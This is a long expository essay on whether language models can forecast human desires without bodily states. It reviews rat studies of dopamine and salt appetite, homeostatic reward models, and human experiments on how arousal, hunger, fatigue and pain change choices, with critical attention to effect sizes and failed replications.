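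Researchers measure wanting in rats by how eagerly the rats approach a reward or work for it. They measure liking by the rats' reactions to taste, such as sticking out the tongue and licking the paws after a pleasant taste, or gaping and shaking the head after a nasty one. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) combined a review with a new study of how much capacity for reward remains after dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is depleted. They concluded that dopamine affects how strongly a reward attracts an animal, but not how pleasant the reward is or what the animal learns about it.

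Drugs that stimulate dopamine can strengthen the wanting that a cue triggers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that pressed a lever in bursts whenever a cue for sugar appeared. Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, made the bursts larger. The bursts began and ended with the cue, which lasted about 30 seconds, and the rats pressed no more than before when it was absent. In related experiments, dopamine-stimulating treatments made rats want sugar more without making them like it more.

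One of these experiments gave rats two cues in a row, followed by sugar. The early cue was more informative because it predicted both the later cue and the sugar, and neurons in a brain region called the ventral pallidum normally fired most in response to it. After amphetamine, firing shifted towards the later cue, during which the rats also poked their noses into the sugar dish more. The neurons' response to the sugar itself did not change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation assumes prediction peaks at the early cue and wanting at the later one.

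These results pose a problem for the theory that desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, because the drugged rats worked harder for sugar they enjoyed no more than before. A system that had learned only that people pursue what they enjoy would often predict what people do correctly, but it would be wrong about addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that drugs make the dopamine system of some vulnerable people lastingly oversensitive, so that they want the drug more without liking it more. A system could still find this pattern in text, because people with addictions often write about craving something they no longer enjoy.

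Hunger and similar states usually change both wanting and liking. Food tastes better to a hungry person and warmth feels better to a cold one, an effect physiologists call alliesthesia. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that the body's state has a similar effect on cues for a reward, so that the smell of a bakery attracts a hungry person much more than a full one. In everyday life, this effect is hard to separate from learning, because everyone has smelled bread while hungry many times. To separate the two, an experiment needs to put an animal in a bodily state it has never been in before.

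### Disgusting salt becomes attractive

Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so they never experience a shortage. Robinson and Berridge (2013) used this fact in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who wrote the papers on dopamine and addiction.) They fitted 12 rats with a tube into the mouth, because rats will not usually drink very salty water by choice. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, followed by a squirt of 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever predicted neither solution.

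The rats quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that together mimic the brain's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again without any squirts, so that no rat could discover that salt now tasted good.

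The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the third lever did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Over 80% of the rats also showed facial reactions of liking while the salt lever was out, although salt that strong had disgusted them every time they had tasted it.

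Later that day the researchers gave the rats the salt solution again, and they now reacted as if it tasted good. But tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Five days later, after the rats had eaten enough salt to recover, the lever had become partly repellent again, even though they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

Measurements of brain activity are consistent with this account. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. Sodium depletion together with the salt lever raised Fos in the nucleus accumbens far more than depletion alone did. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks in activity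 larger than those for sugar.

Twelve rats is a small sample, but essentially all of them showed the reversal. The experiment does not separate wanting from liking, because a shortage of sodium increases both. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive, but that would not explain why the rats ignored the third lever.

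### Why a record of past values predicts the opposite

Many models of learning store one number for each cue and adjust it after every experience:

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If disgusting salt is worth −1, pleasant salt is worth +1, and α is 0.1, the salt lever has a value close to −1 after many pairings. That value is unchanged when the sodium-depleted rat sees the lever again, so the model predicts that the rat will back away. No salt arrives during the test, so the reward is zero and the value rises to about −0.9, then −0.81, but it can never rise above zero. Even if pleasant salt had followed the lever every time, the value would have become positive only after the seventh squirt.

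Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have stored not just the lever's value but also what it predicted, a salty taste. They could then work out afresh what that taste was worth in their new state. Theorists call this kind of learning model-based, because the animal uses a model of what leads to what. But a model built only from the rats' own experience would not have been enough, because every memory they had of intense salt was unpleasant. Their brains must have turned the signal of a sodium shortage into a positive value for saltiness without learning to do so from experience, presumably because evolution had built in the connection.

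Rats do not always adjust their actions immediately to a new bodily state. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which sodium-depleted rats failed to choose actions that would have earned them salt until they tasted it again, this time while depleted. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found something similar with rats that had learned to dislike sugar water. Rats that had not tasted it since acquiring the aversion kept pressing a lever for it as if nothing had changed. An animal can therefore respond immediately to a cue in a new bodily state and still misjudge what an action is worth in that state.

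Unlike the rat, a language model has no inherited link between low sodium and the appeal of salt, but its training text probably includes descriptions of salt hunger and may include the 2013 paper itself. If the model correctly predicts what the rats did, it may only be recalling the result.

### A bodily factor applied to a learned reward

Zhang and colleagues keep the learned values and add a bodily factor, κ (kappa), that acts on them when the animal meets the cue again. Their model has two versions:

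Ṽ(s_t) = κ r_t + γV(s_(t+1))

Ṽ(s_t) = r_t + log κ + γV(s_(t+1))

The situation at time *t* is s_t, for example a lever sticking out of the wall. Ṽ(s_t) is how strongly the cue attracts the animal then, and r_t is the reward the animal has learned to connect with it. V(s_(t+1)) is the learned value of whatever comes next, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces that value because it lies in the future. κ is a positive number that represents the body's present state relative to its state during learning. If the state has not changed, κ is 1 and both versions leave the learned value unchanged. An appetite makes κ greater than 1, and satiety makes it less than 1.

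Multiplication works for ordinary hunger, which makes attractive food more attractive, but it cannot explain the salt experiment. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −1.3 and κ is 5, both figures from Zhang and colleagues' illustrative simulations. Ignoring what comes next, multiplying gives −6.5, so the rat should find the lever even more repulsive. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, gives about +0.3, which makes the lever attractive. A negative κ would also reverse the sign, but it would make the most disgusting of several salt solutions the most attractive, and Zhang and colleagues think real reversals rarely work that way.

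Each appetite has its own κ. In a sodium-depleted rat, κ is high for salt and stays near 1 for sugar, which is why only the response to the salt lever changed. The model has no formula for calculating κ from blood sodium, so although it describes a reversal well, it could not have been used to predict how severe a shortage would produce one. A forecaster would also need to know beforehand whether the cue's value changes sign, because that determines whether to multiply or add. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as a step towards a better one, and list how each appetite selects its targets as an unsolved problem.

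### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body's needs instead. Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to the levels it needs. They treat the state of the body as a list of such quantities, H = (h₁, …, h_N), where N is how many there are. Each quantity has an ideal level, or set point, which they write as h₁*, …, h_N*. Drive is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points together:

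D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If K lists how much a meal or a drink changes each quantity, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose food is the only need, *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, so drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A meal adds 2 units.

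| Distance below the set point | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is worth more than four times as much to a very hungry person as to a slightly hungry one, and someone who is already full is better off without it. For a person 1 unit below the set point, the reward is exactly zero, because the meal leaves her 1 unit above it. If the quantity is sodium instead of food, the same equation produces the reversal in the salt experiment, since two units of salt are bad for a rat that needs none and very good for a rat that is 10 units short. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to sodium in more detail. But the rat must still connect the lever with the taste, and the taste with sodium.

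Keramati and Gutkin require *n* to be greater than *m*, and *m* to be greater than 1. The first condition makes food more rewarding as hunger grows. Under the second, one need reduces the value of satisfying another. Suppose the person who is 3 units short of food is also 5 units short of water. Her drive is the square root of 3⁴ + 5⁴, about 26.6, and the meal reduces it only to about 25.0, so the meal is now worth about 1.6 instead of 8.

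The theory also explains why an animal that pursues reward would keep its body stable. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay, the total reward equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later drives. Because the starting drive is fixed, maximising reward also minimises time spent far from the set points. Without discounting, the total would depend only on where the body started and finished, so someone who starved for a week and then ate her way back to normal would get the same total reward as someone who ate every day.

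Because the theory includes learning, it also covers actions that animals take before any need arises. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, and the fall in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce this in a simulation, and argue that the κ model cannot, because the body is still in its normal state when the cue appears. Engineers have since used the same definition of reward in artificial agents with simulated needs, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

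### Taste as an estimate

Digestion is slow, so an animal cannot wait for its drive to fall before it learns what is worth eating. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates K from taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount into the stomach. The water in the stomach still satisfied their thirst. On this theory, people like saccharin because its sweetness leads the brain to expect energy that never arrives.

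Very tasty food requires a further change. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, which does not depend on need:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If the woman's chocolate adds 2 units and has a bonus of 3, it is worth −1 when she is full at half past two and 11 when she is 3 units short at six. With a bonus of 5, it would be worth eating even straight after lunch. When drive is the square of distance, a bonus of T has the same effect as making her T/(2K) units hungrier, where K is the number of units the food adds. Adding a bonus may describe overeating accurately, but it weakens the theory as an explanation, because a large enough bonus can account for anyone eating anything.

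### Whether the equations need a body

Both models support the view that forecasting what someone wants requires information about the state of their body. If a forecaster leaves out H or κ, the salt lever has a single value for the rat and the chocolate has a single value for the woman. The best forecast is then an average over all the states they are in, which will be wrong whenever their state is far from average. More data on past choices will not correct this unless the data include something about the state of the body at the time.

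But in the equations the body is only a variable. Anyone with the formula and a value for H can calculate the reward, even if they have never been short of sodium. Both formulas are in published papers, which counts against the claim that the relation between bodily states and desires cannot be recovered from text. However, researchers needed experiments on living animals to find the formulas, so bodies were necessary as a source of evidence.

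A sceptic could fairly object that knowing the general form of the function is much less than knowing the function for a real person. Keramati and Gutkin assume that set points are fixed and that the brain reads the body's state without error. They suggest that relaxing these assumptions might help explain drug tolerance and anorexia. Their theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated quantity, so it does not apply to the desire for company or novelty, or to the urge to check a phone. Neither model describes what hunger feels like.

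Finding values for the parameters is a more practical problem. Zhang and colleagues chose their values of κ for illustration, and Keramati and Gutkin set *n*, *m* and the set points so that their simulations would run. Both papers test their models against animal behaviour or recordings from animal brains, and neither estimates the parameters from human choices. To use the drive equation for the woman with the chocolate, a researcher would need her set point, her distance from it at six o'clock, the two exponents and the size of the bonus. Hunger has no agreed unit, and it depends on stomach stretch, blood sugar and several hormones. Her typed answer, "very hungry", shows roughly which side of her set point she is on, but not whether she is 3 units away or 10.

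## Experiments on how arousal, hunger, fatigue and pain change choices

Researchers cannot deplete volunteers of sodium as they do rats. Instead, they induce milder states with a missed breakfast, a day of difficult mental tasks or a hot plate against the forearm, and compare people's choices in those states with their choices otherwise. Hardly anyone doubts that such states affect choices. But the case against language models depends on the effects being large, so the size of each effect matters more than whether it exists.

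Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individual scores lie from their average. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If d is 0.8, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group outscores one from the other group about 71% of the time. If d is 0.1, this happens about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

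### Sexual arousal

The best-known experiment, Ariely and Loewenstein's *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), found some of the largest effects. The researchers gave laptops to 35 male students at Berkeley, who answered questions at home by moving a marker between "no" (0) and "yes" (100). In the arousal sessions, the men masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and the program accepted answers only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100. Eleven men answered only in their ordinary state. The other 24 answered in both states, at least a day apart, so the researchers could compare each man's answers in the two states.

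| Question | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history | 88 | 69 |
| Would use one even if she might change her mind while he fetched it | 86 | 60 |
| Thinks a condom decreases sexual pleasure | 66 | 78 |
| Would keep trying to have sex after a date says no | 20 | 45 |
| Thinks a woman can get pregnant even if the man withdraws first | 92 | 92 |
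| Thinks a good friend can pass on a sexually transmitted disease | 86 | 89 |

The men knew as much about pregnancy and disease when they were aroused as when they were not, but arousal changed how much risk they said they would accept. If actions depend on beliefs and desires, arousal must have acted mainly on the men's desires. Factual questions about sex are therefore not enough to test whether a language model can predict how arousal changes behavior. Whether withdrawal prevents pregnancy does not depend on anyone's bodily state, and a model can learn the answer from any health leaflet. It could answer every such question correctly and still predict that an aroused man will behave as he said he would when he was not aroused.

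The steady answers about pregnancy also count against inattention as an explanation. The aroused men had to switch between photographs, an arousal scale and the questions, so some may have stopped paying attention and clicked more or less at random. Random clicking pulls averages towards the middle of the scale, which could explain why low answers rose and high ones fell, but it would also have lowered the pregnancy average of 92.

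The paper labels its figures for spread as standard deviations, but they fit its p-values only if they are standard errors. If so, the average answer to the first condom question fell by about 0.8 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the answers also rose from about 13 points to about 31, so some men's answers must have fallen much further than others'.

Ariely and Loewenstein asked men what they would do but did not observe their behaviour. Arousal may have made the men more candid without changing what they wanted. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that candour should have affected answers to embarrassing questions most, but answers to innocuous questions changed about as much. They suspect that the answers men gave while aroused better predict what they do in that state, but they could not check this. Their sample was also small and included no women.

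Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory with men and women. In their first study, 84 students in Germany listened through headphones to an erotic story or to someone describing experiences with cats. In the second, 86 students heard erotic or neutral stories that were better matched in length and structure. The students then answered up to eight of the original questions on which arousal had made the biggest difference, and eight about non-sexual behaviour that people frown on.

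The aroused students gave higher answers to the sexual questions, with effect sizes (d) of 0.94 for men and 0.51 for women in the first study, and 0.48 and 0.67 in the second. Arousal had no detectable effect on the non-sexual questions, so it had not simply made people careless about what others think.

These figures leave out 35 people whose reported arousal did not match the story they had heard. When Imhoff and Schmidt included them, the effect was only just significant in the first study and not significant in the second (p = 0.11). Excluding them could bias the result, because people who are easily aroused by a story might have given higher answers anyway. Imhoff and Schmidt raise the same objection to earlier studies that measured arousal without manipulating it. But the stories were a weak stimulus, so one would expect a smaller effect. Average arousal in the first study was 32 out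 of 100, far below the 75 that the Berkeley program required.

*Love on the Brain*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, compared how 91 men and women responded to explicit video clips and to clips meant to cause anger, amusement or little emotion. Arousal again made people's stated sexual decisions riskier, but by less than in the original study. Participants' ratings of their own arousal did not agree with the physiological measurements, which is a problem for experiments that rely on such ratings.

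The effect of arousal nearly disappears when the choices concern money or snacks. In *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016) showed 144 men either explicit photographs or pictures of things like office supplies. After each picture, the men did a sum, chose between gambles, chose between money now and money next week, guessed a quantity or picked a snack. Each man completed 80 rounds and received the outcome of one of them, so his choices had real consequences.

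Men who saw the explicit pictures chose the larger sum of money 63.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others, and the healthier snack 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.1%. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. The men who saw the pictures took somewhat more risks when they stood to gain, and an irrelevant number on the screen misled them slightly more. Three earlier studies had found that sexual images made men much more impatient, but Jahedi and colleagues point out that most experiments of this kind used few people and hypothetical rewards.

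Arousal was mild here too, at 2.74 on a five-point scale. The small effects could reflect the weak arousal, the real stakes, or choices that had nothing to do with sex. Imhoff and Schmidt's results on non-sexual questions suggest that the last explanation is part of the answer. That explanation would also fit the models of motivation in which each appetite has its own bodily factor.

### Hunger

Researchers studying hunger can offer people the food it makes them want. March and Gluth (2025), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, asked 70 people in Hamburg to come to the laboratory twice after fasting overnight. On one visit they drank a protein shake that supplied a quarter of their daily calories, and on the other they had nothing. Each time they made 190 choices between two foods while a camera tracked their eyes. Every food appeared as a photograph with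 its Nutri-Score, a label that grades nutritional quality from a green A to a red E. At the end of each visit they received a food they had chosen.

On a 100-point scale, hunger fell by about 36 points over the visit with the shake and rose by about 22 over the visit without it. People chose the tastier food slightly more often when hungry, with an effect of 0.27 in log odds (95% interval 0.03 to 0.52). Someone who picked the tastier food 60% of the time when full would pick it about 66% of the time when hungry. A standard conversion gives a d of about 0.15. The effect was markedly stronger when March and Gluth compared foods by calories or by how much people had said they wanted to eat them.

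The researchers explain the shift with a diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence for one food or the other until it reaches a threshold and then chooses. The speed and direction depend on where she is looking. Call the tastier food 1 and the healthier food 2, and let T and H be her ratings of their taste and healthiness. While she looks at the photograph of food 1, evidence in its favour builds up in proportion to

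ω(T₁ − θT₂) + (1 − ω)φ(H₁ − θH₂)

Here ω is the weight she gives to taste relative to health. The factor θ reduces the influence of the food she is not looking at, and φ reduces the influence of health while she looks at a photograph rather than a label. When she looks at the photograph of food 2 instead, θ applies to the ratings of food 1.

Hunger changed two of these numbers. The plausible range for ω rose from 0.70–0.83 to 0.79–0.92, and the range for φ fell from 0.43–1.12 to between −0.35 and 0.61. So hungry people cared more about taste and gave little or no weight to a nutrition label unless they were looking at it.

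Suppose a chocolate bar scores 8 for taste and 2 for health, and a bowl of yoghurt scores 5 for taste and 8 for health. With the middle value of each range and θ = 0.65, evidence for the chocolate builds up at a rate of 3.1 while a full person looks at it, and 4.0 while a hungry person does. When a full person looks at the yoghurt, the rate is about −1.0, so she moves towards choosing the yoghurt. For a hungry person the rate is close to zero. Looking at the yoghurt has little effect on her choice because she is no longer thinking about why she might choose it.

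These parameters come from human choices, whereas those in the drive equations for rats were largely assumptions. But they describe only two conditions, with and without the shake, and the model does not specify what ω would be after two days without food.

The research group also found that hungry people spent more time looking at the tastier food, and that this accounted for part of hunger's effect on choice. In a follow-up, their estimates suggest that attention explained only 0.08 of a total effect of 0.27. They describe attention as fully explaining the effect because the remaining 0.19 was no longer statistically significant.

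Participants knew whether they had just drunk a filling shake, so their expectations may also have contributed. March and Gluth cite an experiment by Khalid and colleagues in which people drank plain water labelled as increasing or decreasing hunger, and the labels changed both their hunger ratings and how much they wanted food. In their own experiment, March and Gluth found no sign of the kind of bias towards one answer that the water labels had produced, but they do not rule out other effects of expectation. If part of hunger's effect on choice depends on what people believe about being hungry, a system trained on text has better access to that part than to the physical state of the stomach.

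The follow-up, *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* (March, Ting and colleagues, 2026), reports two more tasks that the same 70 people did on the same visits. In one, they chose between a smaller book token soon and a larger one later. In the other, they divided money between themselves and a charity. Hunger did not significantly change choices in either task, and March and colleagues conclude that its effects are confined to food.

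The choices alone do not support so strong a conclusion. The estimated effects of hunger were nearly the same size, at 0.198 in log odds for food and 0.188 for patience. The food estimate just reached significance (p = 0.049) and the less precise patience estimate did not (p = 0.19), but this is poor evidence that only the food effect is real. The eye movements support the researchers' view more clearly, because hunger changed where people looked only in the food task. Results from other laboratories are mixed on money. One earlier study found that hunger made people less patient about food and, to a smaller extent, about other rewards, while several found no effect and at least one found the opposite.

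### Mental fatigue

For years the standard account of mental fatigue was ego depletion, the theory that every act of self-control depletes the same limited resource. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues left students alone with fresh chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. Students who were allowed to eat only the radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those allowed to eat the biscuits lasted about 19.

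Large replications have not supported the theory of ego depletion. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues organised 23 laboratories to run the same short test on more than 2,000 people, and found an effect size (d) of 0.04. Kathleen Vohs, who had long worked on the theory with Baumeister, led another test in 36 laboratories with over 3,500 people, and found an effect size of 0.06. The men in the snack experiment by Jahedi and colleagues also made 80 decisions in a row without choosing unhealthy snacks more often as they went on, although the theory predicts that their willpower should have worn down.

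A few minutes of effort may be too little to tire people. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions*, Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione (2016) studied three groups for more than six hours. One group did hard tasks that involved holding items in memory and switching between rules, another did easy versions, and the third spent the day at leisure. At intervals, everyone chose between a smaller sum of money immediately and a larger sum later. Only the group with the hard tasks chose the immediate money more often as the day went on. Brain scans linked this change to reduced activity in part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control.

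The comparison with easy tasks is the design's best feature. Both groups spent the same long day in a laboratory, but only the group given harder tasks became more impatient, so boredom and the time of day are unlikely explanations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Financial Impulsivity Increases as the Workday Wears On*, the researchers cautioned that the findings were not conclusive.

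Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues proposed a chemical cause in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (2022). They again gave one group hard tasks and another easy ones for about a working day, and measured substances in the brain with magnetic resonance spectroscopy. The hard-task group shifted towards rewards that came soon and took little effort, and ended the day with more glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal, in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that the build-up makes this region harder to use, so people fall back on easier choices. The experiment shows that glutamate and impatience rose in the same group, but not that one caused the other. Pessiglione worked on both day-long studies, and both had far fewer participants than the ego depletion replications, which tested thousands of people.

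Some effects of fatigue may not appear in an average. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, compared people who had done 60 to 90 minutes of taxing work with people who had watched relaxing videos. They found that fatigue made preferences unstable. If tiredness makes one person bolder and another more cautious, the average stays the same while each person becomes harder to predict.

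Choices about money next week are also a poor test of how fatigue changes desire, since tired people mostly want to stop. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021) repeatedly asked people, as they tired, whether a reward was worth a given effort. Their model contains two hidden quantities that both reduce the willingness to work. One rises with effort and falls with rest, while the other builds up gradually and does not recover during a short break. A forecaster who knew only that someone had just had a break would therefore overestimate her willingness to continue late in a session.

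The most quoted evidence on how fatigue and hunger change choices is a 2011 analysis of 1,112 parole rulings in Israel by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour started each session at about 65%, fell almost to zero, and returned to about 65% after the judges had stopped to eat. No laboratory study of hunger or fatigue has found an effect close to this size.

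Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon replied that the order of the cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that a good part of the drop could arise from scheduling. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will produce a run of refusals without being any harsher. Even if some effect of hunger or fatigue is real, the original figures probably exaggerate it greatly.

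The story is widely repeated online, usually without the objections, and so is ego depletion. A language model trained on both might predict that hunger and tiredness change people's decisions far more than they do.

### Pain

In *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* (2017), Koppel, Andersson and colleagues pressed a heated plate against the forearms of 107 people in Sweden while they made decisions about money. Each person had chosen the temperature in advance, up to 49 °C, as the border between painful and too painful. The participants who were asked to rate the pain gave it an average of 8.4 out of 10. Everyone also made the same kinds of decisions with the plate at a comfortable 32 °C, and the researchers paid out one decision at random.

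People in pain chose a gamble over a certain gain 68% of the time, compared with 63% without pain, an effect size of d = 0.12. Pain had no clear effect when they chose between losses. Pain also made them about 7 percentage points more likely to take money immediately rather than wait up to six days for more.

The evidence that pain increased impatience is stronger than the evidence that it increased gambling. The increase in gambling barely reached significance (p = 0.042), and when Koppel and colleagues estimated a single measure of risk aversion from the same choices, it did not differ reliably between the conditions. People who started with the painful round also gambled more in both rounds than those who started with the painless one. That could be a lasting effect of the pain or a difference between the groups.

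People with a hot plate on their arm gambled slightly more, the opposite of what a common theory had predicted. The theory holds that people have a fast, intuitive way of deciding and a slower, reflective one, and that pain should interfere with the reflective one, making people more cautious about gains and bolder about losses. An earlier experiment had found roughly that pattern after people held a hand in ice-cold water, but they made their choices after taking the hand out, so they may have been stressed rather than in pain. Someone who had read only the theory and the ice-water experiment would have wrongly predicted that people would gamble less with a hot plate on their arm.

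Neither experiment measured the most obvious desire pain creates, the desire for it to stop. To measure that, researchers would have to let people buy relief, for example by giving up part of their payment to have the plate cooled. The effect would surely be much larger than 0.12.

### How large the effects are

| State | Study | What people chose or said | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Ariely and Loewenstein | Intention to use a condom | about 0.8 |
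| Arousal | Imhoff and Schmidt | Answers to sexual questions | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| Arousal | Jahedi and colleagues | Real snacks | about 0.05 |
| Hunger | March and Gluth | Real food | about 0.15 |
| Fatigue, minutes of effort | Two multi-laboratory replications | Performance on self-control tasks | 0.04 and 0.06 |
| Pain | Koppel and colleagues | Real gambles for gains | 0.12 |

The day-long fatigue studies are not in the table because they measured a gradual change within each group, which is hard to convert into the same units. The figures in the table are only roughly comparable, because some experiments compared people with themselves and others compared separate groups, and the figures for snacks and food are conversions from choice frequencies.

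The large effects all come from people stating what they would do about sex, while the small ones mostly come from real choices, often about things that have little to do with the bodily state. It is hard to tell which matters more, whether the choice is real or how closely it relates to the bodily state. Only the hunger experiments had people make real choices about what they lacked, and the effect was still small. This suggests that the Berkeley figures would shrink if someone could observe what the men did.

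But the hunger was also mild. If food becomes more rewarding as the shortage grows, as in the drive model, a missed breakfast should have only a small effect. During the Second World War, the physiologist Ancel Keys kept 36 volunteers in Minnesota on about half their usual food for six months. Many became obsessed with eating, and some collected recipes and cookbooks. The study had no control group and no reported effect size for the cookbook collecting, but the change was clearly large. There is therefore good evidence that severe bodily states strongly change people's desire for things related to those states, such as food during starvation. There is only weak evidence that mild hunger or tiredness strongly changes how people choose between sums of money.

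A forecaster can also do well without knowing about the states in these experiments. If a person picks the tastier food 60% of the time when full and 66% when hungry, the best single guess is the tastier food in both cases, so a system that ignored hunger would make the same guesses as one that measured it perfectly. The two systems would differ only if researchers asked for probabilities, or chose cases in which hunger changes which food the person is more likely to pick.

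## Experiments on predicting desire from a different bodily state

People are themselves hungry or full, tired or rested, when they predict what someone else will want. This might help, since a hungry person can draw on her own hunger, but it might mislead her if the other person has just eaten. To find out, psychologists ask people in one bodily state to make choices or predictions for a different one. The participants' errors indicate what a body adds to prediction, and so what a language model loses by not having one.

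### Visceral factors

The theory behind most of these experiments comes from the economist George Loewenstein. In *Out of Control* (1996), he groups hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug cravings and emotions as visceral factors. Each feels good or bad in itself and changes how much a person wants other things. Tastes change much more slowly. A man may like barbecued chicken for decades, but his hunger for it disappears once he has eaten.

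Loewenstein makes two main claims. First, a visceral factor that someone feels now affects her behaviour more than she thinks it should, and an intense one crowds out almost every other goal. Second, people give too little weight to visceral factors that they will feel later, that they felt in the past, or that someone else is feeling. This leads to the hot-cold empathy gap, where a person in a cold state, with no strong visceral factor at work, underestimates how much a hot state will affect her behaviour. Loewenstein adds that a hot state affects even decisions about a time when it will have passed.

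His best example is a 1984 study of childbirth by Jay Christensen-Szalanski. Most of the pregnant women in the study wanted to avoid anaesthesia, but most changed their minds once labour began to hurt. None changed her mind before labour started, so they were not simply growing less resolute as the day approached. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so having felt the pain did not help them predict what they would want when they felt it again.

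In 2003, Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin expressed the error as a formula:

predicted value = (1 − b) × value in the future state + b × value in the present state

The number b measures the bias. If b is 0, the prediction is correct, and if b is 1, the person expects to always want what she wants now.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

For *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a Mars bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. The researchers also told them which of these two times the snack would arrive, which made four groups of 50. A week later they let everyone choose again, and denied having any record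 of the original choices.

| State when choosing in advance | State when the snack arrived | Unhealthy snack, chosen in advance | Unhealthy snack, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | about 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | about 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | about 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | about 70% |

The figures for the day itself are approximate because they come from the shares of each group that changed their minds.

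People allowed for the state they would be in, but not enough. Those who had just had lunch chose an unhealthy snack 30 percentage points more often for a time when they would be hungry than for another time after lunch. People who were already hungry chose one for the hungry time 22 points more often still. Hungry people made the opposite error. When choosing for a time when they would be full, they picked an unhealthy snack 18 points more often than people who were full when they chose. If the percentages can stand in for values, b is about 0.4 for full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry and about 0.35 for hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full.

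A bias of that size would be enough to explain why the woman with the chocolate breaks her resolution. In the drive model, with a bonus of 3 for taste, the chocolate was worth −1 to her at half past two and 11 at six. With b at 0.4, she would expect at half past two that it would be worth only 6.2 at six. If keeping to her diet is worth 8 to her, which is more than 6.2 but less than 11, she will sincerely resolve to keep to it and then break it.

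Read and van Leeuwen used the time of day as a substitute for measuring hunger. People may want chocolate at five o'clock because they are tired or usually have some then. But in 2016, Tiziana de-Magistris and Azucena Gracia found a similar bias in auctions with real money, where hungry people bid more than full people for cheese they would receive later.

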